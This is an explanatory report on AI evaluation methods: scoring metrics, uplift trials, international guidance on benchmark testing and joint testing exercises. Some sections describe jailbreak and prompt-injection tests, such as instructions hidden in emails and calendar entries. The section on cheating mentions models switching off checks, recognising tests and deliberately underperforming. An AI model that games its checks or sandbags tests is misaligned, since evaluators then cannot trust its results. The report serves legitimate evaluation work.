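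If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 30%. Pass@5 is the chance that a set of five attempts includes at least one success. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 21 include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A tester who instead assumed five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Two testers can therefore report different pass@5 scores from the same ten runs. For a benchmark with many tasks, the tester calculates pass@k for each task and averages the results.

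Applied to The Last Ones, the formula gives Kimi K3 a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@5 of 50%. The closed model that succeeded in six of its ten attempts has a pass@1 of 60% and a pass@5 of 100%, because only four attempts failed and any group of five must include a success. The model could still fail five new attempts. Estimates from so few attempts are also imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval for one success in ten ranges from about 0.3% to 45%.

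Institutes don't always report scores by the same rule, even within one document. For most benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gives a percentage of questions answered, tasks completed or tests passed, but for PortBench it gives the maximum percentage of hidden checks that the model's program passed. A code that cites a score therefore also needs to state the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

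### Time horizon

A percentage score stops being informative once models solve nearly every task. The time horizon delays this problem by expressing ability as the length of task a model can do. METR, an independent evaluator in California, popularised the metric. Evaluators record or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then run the model on tasks of many lengths. The model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks, so evaluators fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

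A simple version of the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. If b is set to 1 for simplicity, a model with an eight-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on a two-hour task, so it succeeds 80% of the time. On a 32-hour task its odds are 1 to 4, so it succeeds 20% of the time.

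The same model can have a time horizon of eight hours at 50% reliability and two hours at 80%, so a threshold of "one working day" is unclear unless it specifies the success rate. The horizon also measures how long tasks take humans, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes, or may use far more computing power than anyone would pay for.

The result also depends on the tasks. UK AISI finds that the length of task models can complete in its "narrow cyber suite" doubles every few months. This is evidence about performance on similar cyber tasks, and perhaps a basis for forecasting it. It is weak evidence of how long a model could run a laboratory or a business, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how clear the goal is and how easily the model can check its work.

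### Human uplift studies

Agent tasks show what a model can do by itself. For biological and chemical weapons, the more pressing worry is often that a person will use a model for advice. The relevant measure is then uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. People in the baseline condition can normally search the web, since a model that only repeats what a search engine finds gives a criminal very little extra help.

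The most convincing way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Evaluators recruit people with the right level of skill and randomly assign them to use either the model and the web or the web alone. Everyone attempts the same task with the same time limit, and experts mark the results without knowing who had the model. For safety, the task is usually a harmless substitute for the dangerous one.

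Suppose 50 people have the model and 20 succeed, while 10 of the 50 without it succeed. The uplift is 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points. One could also say that the model doubled the success rate, which sounds more alarming. Neither number is very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 38 points. A trial this size could miss a modest effect, so a company that found "no significant uplift" in it would not have shown that there was no uplift.

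*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methodological problems with such trials. People in the control group may secretly use another AI model, and search engines now give AI-written answers, so the baseline keeps changing. Participants also get better at using models, so a trial on last year's novices may understate what this year's novices could do. If a trial takes months, its results may apply to a model that the developer has already replaced.

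National guidance on tests and metrics is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November that a draft, SP 2400-801, was open for comment until 22 February 2027. A company could consult the draft now, though NIST may change it before the final version.

Trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use question sets instead. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the American company Scale AI built with CAISSI. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and its makers keep the data private so that models can't be trained on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when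 they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to find out how much uplift a novice could get. But the reported results compare models' answers and risk ratings with those of experts, rather than comparing novices who had a model with novices who didn't. A model that gets two thirds of the questions right might help a beginner a great deal, or its wrong answers might come at steps where a single error ruins the work. DualChem can identify models that deserve a trial with human participants, which is needed to measure uplift.

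### Safeguard tests

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or adding a separate filter. Testers give the model requests it should refuse and count how often it complies, first with plain requests and then with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round the safeguards.

For its cyber test, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests and picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. It also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a model can appear to comply without giving any useful information. GLM-5.2 refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

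CAISI also gave the same model ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without any openly malicious framing, and the model refused none of them. The earlier results would look reassuring in a Model Report, but they only support a claim about blunt requests. The ExploitBench results support a claim about requests that look like ordinary security work, which real attackers can choose to make. CAISI's biology test records whether a model complies and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct.

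Another of CAISI's tests, HijackEval, covers attacks on the user. The model works as an assistant in a simulated office, and the tester hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document to see whether the model follows them. CAISI tries 31 public attacks and reports the success rate of the best one. Picking the best of many attacks can inflate the score, because one may have done well by luck, so CAISI chooses the attack on one set of cases and measures it on another. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but an automated system that kept searching for new ones eventually had some success.

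UK AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. In the work behind the Trends Report, that time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This time indicates how much effort a skilled attacker with the institute's methods and access would need. It cannot show that a safeguard is secure, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the search.

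Users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for these models as a lower bound on how easy they are to misuse. In its capability tests, CAISI ran American models with their separate filters turned off, but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into every model. Under Appendix 3 of the EU code, evaluators should have the version with the fewest safeguards, which might score higher.

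### Separating a model's ability from the difficulty of the test

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the test is, in effect, a sample. If a model scores 33% on the 100 practice servers, that is its benchmark accuracy, and its accuracy on servers in general may differ.

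The estimate can be the same for both, but the uncertainty is not. Let n be the number of tasks and r the number of attempts at each. Call the variance in success rates between tasks B, and the average variance between attempts at the same task W. Then:

variance for benchmark accuracy = W / (n × r)

variance for generalised accuracy = B / n + W / (n × r)

If the success rates in the earlier example (100% on 30 servers, 10% on another 30 and zero on the rest) are the model's true rates, B is 0.194 and W is 0.027. With ten attempts per server, the 95% margin of error on the 33% score is about ±1 point as an estimate for these servers alone, and about ±9 points as an estimate for servers of this kind in general.

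Making ten attempts per server instead of one narrows the second margin only from 9.2 points to 8.7, whereas using 400 servers instead of 100 would halve it. If testers make ten attempts, as the finding recommends, the result could be more repeatable but still leave a company with little idea how the model would do on a network outside the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

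Keller and colleagues also recommend a more ambitious tool, the generalised linear mixed model. It is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the probability that an AI model succeeds at a question, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The statistician feeds the results of many AI models on many questions into software, which finds the abilities and difficulties that fit best. The software treats the difficulties as random draws from a population of questions, usually assumed to follow a bell curve, which lets it estimate performance on questions outside the test.

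The researchers tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower confidence intervals. It also revealed patterns that an average hides. Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their results varied more between questions on one set and more between attempts at the same question on the other.

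The extra precision depends on further assumptions, for example about the shape of the bell curve. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these against the data. A company that gave the AI Office only the narrower interval, without the assumptions, would be reporting an incomplete result.

CAISI combines benchmarks into one ability score using item response theory, a close relative of this method. On its scale, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. CAISI also used item response theory to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one set of hacking challenges from a subset of them. Estimates based on less data are more uncertain, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wider interval than other models' because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

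CAISI then converts a model's ability into a time lag by finding when an American model first reached the same level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about six months behind overall, matching a model from December 2025, and about four months behind on cyber tasks, matching one from February 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported an overall gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The AI Security Institute looked only at cyber abilities and found that both models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes broadly agree on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities. For DeepSeek, CAISI's figure covers overall ability and the AI Security Institute's covers only cyber, so it would be a mistake to quote either as "the gap".

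### Software that other organisations use

Inspect has been adopted most widely outside the institute that developed it. It divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. The tester can specify how many times to repeat a task and whether to combine the attempts by averaging, by pass@k or by another rule. Inspect logs each run, so the log file can record these choices, which a score alone does not show.

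CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect and ran FrontierScience, a set of science problems from OpenAI, from UK AISI's public collection. METR has also moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect. Shared software makes it easier to repeat a test, but evaluators can still choose different settings. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks the likely causes are its instructions to the model, the tools around the model and the limit on how much text the model can process. On the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 report, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommended lowered scores by 5–10%.

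Singapore's main tools are for companies that build applications on someone else's model. Moonshot is a free toolkit that combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. The Starter Kit is guidance on testing these applications for problems like made-up answers and leaks of sensitive data, and companies can run its tests in Moonshot. A bank with a customer-service chatbot, for example, needs to know how the whole system behaves, including the documents it can search and the filters around it.

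Singapore's institute developed this point in a note for the Network's Seoul meeting, which the AI Security Institute also summarised. The note advises testers to build realistic environments, to measure how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome, and to combine fixed rules, AI graders and human judgement when scoring. The EU code applies to the model's provider, not the bank. But a provider that sells mainly to banks could use Singapore's methods to match its tests to how its customers use the model, as Appendix 3 requires.

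## The shared guidance on automated evaluations

Singapore's note was one of several papers that accompanied the Network's first agreed guidance on how to run a test. Much of that guidance began as an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI published on 30 January 2026. The draft covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which a model works through a fixed set of tasks and software marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the draft as voluntary advice for technical staff at AI developers, companies that use AI, and third-party evaluators, and invited comments until 31 March.

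The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI asked commenters which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging. The answers could matter in Europe, because the EU code ranks "state of the art" above "best practice", and an emerging practice might count as state of the art without yet being best practice.

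NIST does not seem to have finished the document. The Network still cited the January draft in July. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's news included no final version, though the list may be incomplete.

### From an American draft to an international text

The Network's members discussed evaluation practice in San Diego in December 2025 and published the outcome in February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

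- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose whether to test a model at its best or as ordinary users would meet it
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- estimate uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
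- consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

Two laboratories could follow all eight and still get very different scores from the same model. The members also left open whether an evaluation should start from a risk model (a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to harm), what to prioritise when resources are limited, what to publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

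NIST said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft. The British account of the same meeting doesn't mention the draft, but the next text supports NIST's claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, says that it builds on AI 800-2, and its sections follow the first two parts of the draft almost step by step. It leaves out the draft's third part, on analysis and reporting, although several of the February points concerned reporting. It also has no section on languages.

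Ten members have therefore agreed on a text that is largely American in structure. They include the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules, but the document is advisory and does not bind the office or anyone else.

### Choosing what to measure

The July document is for third-party evaluators who use tests that already exist. They should first write down why they are testing, for instance to compare models or to assess the risk of cyber misuse. Next they define the construct, which is the ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. They should say what the definition excludes. If the ability has several components, they should measure each one separately. Finally, they have to explain why the chosen tasks and metric capture that ability.

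This last step is construct validity. NIST has observed that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. The Network's footnote on construct validity cites Appendix 3 of the EU code, but the appendix does not explicitly call for it, so the voluntary guidance goes further than the code on this point.

To find a test, the evaluator surveys public benchmarks, many of which are included in Inspect or Moonshot. The evaluator should read some of each benchmark's items by hand and record what it claims to measure and how good the evidence for that claim is. If a benchmark is only indirectly related to the construct, the evaluator must support the connection with expertise or a threat model. The items should be varied, neither too easy nor too hard for the models under test, and preferably absent from their training data. A human baseline also helps, since a score of 10% might be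 poor or impressive depending on what people score.

The Network recommends a power analysis to decide how many items an evaluation needs. Suppose one model would score 60% in the long run and another 70%. A tester who treats the two sets of answers as independent needs about 360 items for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Comparing the models item by item usually takes fewer items, but many benchmarks are still too small to distinguish models this close in performance.

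The document also warns that automation may cause evaluators to drift towards measuring abilities that software can mark easily, and away from the one they care about. The Network therefore wants any decision to automate marking to be explicit and to have a reason behind it.

### Same marking, different prompts

The Network says scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always be comparable. If two evaluators mark answers by different rules, nobody can tell whether a gap in scores comes from the models or the marking.

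The guidance allows more variation in how the evaluator obtains the answers. Someone who wants to know how a particular prompt performs should keep the prompt and settings fixed. Someone who wants to know what a model is capable of may need a different prompt for each model, because a prompt that works well for one can work badly for another. This choice could affect how much testing the EU code requires. A company may skip external evaluation if, among other conditions, its new model scores no higher than an earlier one on light-weight benchmarks. If the company gives both models a prompt that it tuned for the older one, the new model may look weaker than it is, even though both are marked in the same way.

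Test conditions should also resemble real use as closely as is practical, and evaluators have to weigh thoroughness against cost. The Network leaves open whether a cheaper evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

### The three-way data split

Capability elicitation is a series of experiments in which the tester changes a prompt or a setting, sees how the model does, and tries again. Reporting the best score can overstate the model's ability, and this error is easy to miss. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 150 questions, and the model would score 60% in the long run with any of them. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically be about 67%, which is 7 points too high through luck alone.

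The Network calls reusing data in this way "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". Its remedy is to divide the test items into three sets with no overlap, and it refers readers to UK AISI's elicitation protocol for the details. This is probably the clearest case of one institute's procedure reaching the international text with its numbers attached. On a benchmark of 200 items, the split might look like this:

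| Set | Network's starting point | Items | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | 4 | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% | 150 | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | 46 | The reported score only |

The tester must not look at the evaluation set until tuning is over, and should record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

The price is precision. For a score p on n items, with one attempt at each, the usual 95% margin of error is:

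margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 points on 46 items, against about 7 points on all 200. To get back to 7 points with the same proportions, the tester would need a benchmark of about 870 items. The margin is widest for small benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, so an evaluation set of 20–30% would contain 8 to 12 tasks.

In this example the split removes a bias of about 7 points but adds about 7 points to the margin of error. The wider margin is easier to allow for than the bias, because readers can see it in a report but can't see how many prompts the tester tried on the same questions. The bias also grows with the number of prompts tried.

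For a company under the EU code, the wider margin of error can decide the result. Suppose its risk tier starts at 50% and its model scores 40%. With 200 items, the margin extends up to about 47%, which is below the tier. With 46 items, it extends up to about 54%, and the company can no longer rule the tier out. The company might therefore want to skip the split, or to do less tuning so that it needs less data. Less tuning could conflict with Appendix 3, which mainly addresses tests that understate a model's abilities, while the split guards against overstating them.

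A footnote in the July document describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is typically what matters. With 2,000 items, the table's proportions would leave 460 for the reported score, giving a margin of about 4.5 points. A tester who decided that 150 items were enough for tuning could report on about 1,850, giving a margin of about 2 points.

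The footnote discusses only very large sets, but its reasoning also applies to small ones. With 200 items, tuning on 50 would leave 146 for the score, with a margin of about 8 points. The tester would then have less evidence for choosing between prompts and might choose a poor one. The right balance depends on how much prompts affect the model's score, which the tester may only learn by tuning. Another option is cross-validation, a standard statistical technique that the Network doesn't discuss. The tester would run four rounds, each time tuning on three quarters of the items and scoring the remaining quarter, so that every item counts once towards the result.

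Splitting a benchmark also reduces comparability, which the Network set out to improve. Two evaluators who split the same benchmark at random will report scores on different questions, and neither score will be strictly comparable with a developer's published score on the whole set. The Network asks evaluators to document how they allocated the items. It would help more if the benchmark's makers fixed one split for everyone, at least while the evaluation items stayed out of training data.

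### Settings that change the answer

Some of the settings a tester adjusts affect how a model produces text. Temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs, because the way a provider groups requests on its computers can change them. More reasoning effort generally raises scores and costs, especially in advanced mathematics. The choice of hosting company can also affect results, since some providers compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in.

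The Network wants evaluators to record all of this, along with whether the model's safeguards were on and any attempts to bypass them, but it does not say which settings to use. It defines elicitation as reaching a level of performance relevant to the objective, which need not be the highest the model can reach. Appendix 3 is stricter, requiring companies to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art.

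### Repeated trials and reliability

The July document advises evaluators to run several trials per item and to balance the number against their budget, but it sets no minimum. In the earlier example, a hypothetical institute found that testers need ten attempts at each server. In this document, that finding would appear only as advice to make "multiple" attempts and record how many.

The evaluator must also choose how to combine the attempts. The Network suggests average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It notes that switching between an average, a majority vote and pass@k changes what the test measures.

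Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) had already argued that this treatment of repeated trials was too weak. It praised the draft's structure but objected that the draft presented the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argued that repeated trials measure whether an AI agent behaves the same way each time, which accuracy cannot measure. For example, two models can both succeed in 70% of attempts at 100 tasks when Model A always solves the same 70 tasks and Model B has a 70% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

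| After five attempts at each task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks solved all five times | 70% | 17% |

A business could use model A by not giving it the 30 tasks it fails, but could hardly rely on model B for anything important.

The researchers divide reliability into four dimensions, which they draw from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gives the same result under the same conditions, and robustness is whether it copes when the wording of a request or the environment changes. Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much damage its failures do. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times, for more than 500 benchmark runs in total. Among models released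 between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary. They used few benchmarks, and the newest models they tested are now about a year old.

Some answer keys in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, were wrong, so an agent that solved an affected task and was confident about it looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

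The comment is persuasive about AI that people want to rely on, but for misuse the table supports the opposite conclusion. A criminal with five tries would much prefer model B, which eventually breaks into nearly everything, and its inconsistency would not protect the hospital. A company assessing dangerous capabilities under the EU code should therefore not present low consistency as reassuring. The company would still need the repeated trials, because a single run cannot distinguish the two models.

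The comment reached NIST on the last day of the consultation. The Network's July document kept the advice to balance trials against budget and cited the Princeton research behind the comment only in its list of further reading on agents.

### Checking the AI grader

Software can mark multiple-choice answers against an answer key. For open-ended answers, such as a plan for an experiment, evaluators increasingly have another AI model do the marking with a rubric. The Network asks evaluators to check a representative sample of the model's marks against human judgement. They may also use several graders and measure how often the graders agree.

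The document mentions one technique, prediction-powered inference, that turns the human check into a correction. Suppose an AI grader marks 1,000 answers and passes 70% of them. People and the grader then both mark 100 further answers. The grader passes eight that the people reject and rejects two that they accept, so on balance it passes six too many in every hundred. The corrected score is:

70% − 6% = 64%

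The margin of error is about 7 points, and most of it comes from the small human sample. The 100 human marks alone would have given a margin of about 9 points, so the AI grader added some precision even though it was biased. A tester who skipped the human check would have reported 70% with a margin of 3 points, a range that looks more precise but excludes the better estimate.

This only works if the human marks are right. Experts may disagree about whether an experimental plan is sound, and judging the answers most relevant to dangerous capabilities often takes the rarest expertise.

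### Records and uncertainty

Much of the July document is ordinary software engineering. Evaluators should number each version of a test so they can trace a result to the exact code that produced it. They should record the version of the model, who hosted it and every relevant setting. They should also keep the full logs of both the model and the AI grader, labelled to distinguish practice runs from the final one. Before a full run, evaluators should do small ones to catch mistakes before they become expensive.

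Published research often falls short of this. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored how fully twelve well-known papers described their evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the software environment. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone and in one pass, so the exact averages are less certain, but the two findings that apply to all eight agent papers are harder to dispute. An outsider would need records of this kind to find out why GLM-5.2 got two slightly different scores on ExploitBench.

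On uncertainty, the Network says only that results should come with standard errors or some kind of interval. Canada's institute goes further in an accompanying paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development). The paper calls for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations and gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, where the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. The interval extends further below the score than above it because a score near the top of the scale has more room to fall. The simple formula used above for the data split ignores this.

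The paper points out that a second model with 87 correct answers might not be better, since the two intervals overlap. But overlap is only a rough guide. If both models answered the same 100 questions, an evaluator can count the questions that one got right and the other got wrong, which sometimes reveals a real difference even when the intervals overlap.

### Cheating and test awareness

A model can score well without solving the task. It may look up the answers online, find a solution left in the test environment, or switch off the checks that its program was failing. The Network advises evaluators to cut off internet access unless the task needs it, isolate the test environment, and read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. When there are too many transcripts to read, another AI model can scan them for cheating, provided people check a sample of its findings.

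A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. If the model mentions this in its output, evaluators should report it and discuss how far it affects the result. The Network acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this as an open line of research. Appendix 3 requires companies to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in a test, but the shared guidance includes only a warning about this and no tested procedure for companies to follow.

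Some faults lie with the evaluator or the host. A badly configured copy of a model can perform worse than the original without any obvious sign in the average score. The Network advises using the exploratory set to check that results are broadly in line with those the developer published. This is hard with only two to five items. A model that is right 60% of the time will get all four items in the earlier example right about 13% of the time, and at most one of them right about 18% of the time. Four items will reveal garbled output, but detecting a moderate loss of ability takes many more, and the tuning set would be the natural source.

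### What the July document leaves out

The Network covers one kind of evaluation and is open about what it excludes. Several of the exclusions are things a provider would need for the full risk assessment under the EU code:

| Outside the document's scope | Where the EU code calls for it |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of AI agents | Cyber offence and loss of control, where the danger lies in what a model does over many steps |
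| Red-teaming and safeguard tests | Appendix 3.3, on testing a model's safeguards |
| Propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave | Loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Human uplift studies | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a person may use the model for advice |
| Building new tests | Risks that no existing benchmark covers, or benchmarks that have become too easy |
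| Interpreting results | Comparing a score with the company's risk tiers |

The document also leaves aside assessments that need a specialist's judgement, and open-world evaluations, an emerging field.

The remaining guidance is still useful for Appendix 3. Separate data for tuning, repeated trials and human checks on AI graders all support a claim of internal validity, and versioned code and full logs support reproducibility. The guidance offers less on external validity, since automatically marked questions seldom resemble the situation that worries a regulator. A company could follow all of it and have a sound method for the light tests at the start of an assessment, but little help with the practice servers in the cyber example. The Network cites Appendix 3 when discussing construct and external validity, but doesn't say whether its own practices would satisfy the appendix.

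The document refers readers to other sources on several of these subjects. For agents, it recommends AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol, among others, and notes that many of its own practices also apply. For uplift, it points to advice from RAND, and NIST has since published its own draft. The Network plans to address agents next. That guidance is overdue, since the most alarming cyber results in the institutes' recent reports all came from agent tasks.

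The most serious gap may be in how to build new tests, because choosing among existing benchmarks only helps if some of them are good. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, writes that audits often find flaws in widely used agent benchmarks, such as automatic checks that miss wrong answers and test environments that a model can exploit. He recommends that subject experts write or specify the tasks, that the tasks be hard enough to challenge the best current models, and that the results show where a model fails as well as how often.

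AI 800-2 covers analysis and reporting, but another commenter wanted it to go further. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) noted that evaluation results increasingly feed into third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and asked NIST to address evaluation for certification. An evaluator comparing two models for a research paper can stop after reporting a margin of 14 points, but a certifier has to approve or reject the model, and neither document explains how to get from the interval to that decision.

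### The members' papers on the open questions

Three institutes each wrote a paper on one of the February questions. The papers give their authors' views, so they carry less weight than the agreed text.

The French paper is about how evaluators should set priorities. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, they should start from the decision at stake, establish who the decision-maker is, run light tests first, and state the limits of what they did. Stating the limits matters because readers can easily mistake a light test that finds nothing for a thorough one. The advice partly fills a gap in the July document, which leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

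Singapore's institute asked how to test systems rather than models. Its paper starts by identifying the risks that matter for the particular system, then covers building datasets that represent that system's real users. A hospital's chatbot and a bank's may run on the same model but need quite different test questions. The Canadian paper adds that a complex system must be described in detail before others can repeat a test of it.

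ISED says evaluators should at least state a test's purpose, the setting it applies to, the method, the exact model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. How much more they disclose depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result, while trusted bodies such as governments and members of the Network may receive sensitive material under controls. The developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. When the test questions are dangerous, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples.

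This layered approach fits the EU code fairly well. The risk that test details could help criminals is a reason to withhold them from the public, but it hardly justifies leaving them out of the Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office.

Withholding data to prevent contamination is harder to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The Canadian paper argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set, because developers can use the public questions to generate similar training material. The exact proportion is still in dispute. But an outsider with only the public questions cannot reproduce the published score, and reproducibility is one of the three things Appendix 3 requires. The paper proposes that impartial third parties, including the Network's members, hold the private questions and run the tests. That would give government institutes a practical role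 in checking companies' results, if companies gave them access to the models.

According to the same paper, evaluators will likely use report templates more. Templates were the subject of another February question, and the paper cites one from CAISI. It warns that a rigid template could encourage gaming but doesn't specify how much freedom to allow. The AI Office was responsible for the question about risk models. Its safety unit wrote a fourth post in the series, and the Canadian paper recommends that post for guidance on choosing which risks and opportunities to test for.

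## What the joint testing exercises found

The Network's members drew on joint testing exercises when they wrote their guidance. They had tested the same models, partly to find out why their results differed, and had published three of these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) found no later one.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
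|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do three institutes get the same score from the same model? | Do a model's safeguards hold outside English? | How should evaluators test AI agents? |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two in each of two strands, unnamed |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking puzzles |
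| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leaks strand |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (hacking) |

### One model in three institutes

The pilot was the simplest of the three exercises. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, each of the three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples.

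Singapore still got 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to two settings. One was the limit on how many tokens (words and pieces of words) a model can produce. A model that reaches the limit halfway through its reasoning never gives an answer. The other was the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it extracts the wrong part. With these settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the UK's was 94.8%.

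The teams deliberately chose different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the passage, so it also shows whether a model makes up answers. The metric is F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
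| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, although each has a margin of error of less than half a point. The margins don't cover the choice of prompt, so someone who read only one of the two reports would think the score much more certain than it was. The prompts differed in several ways, so the teams couldn't say how much each difference contributed to the gap. They suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies, and discussed registering an experiment's design before running it.

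Only the American team ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team wrote its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, which may have widened the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise focused on languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). A cybersecurity evaluation ran in parallel, but the 2026 paper covers only the multilingual work.

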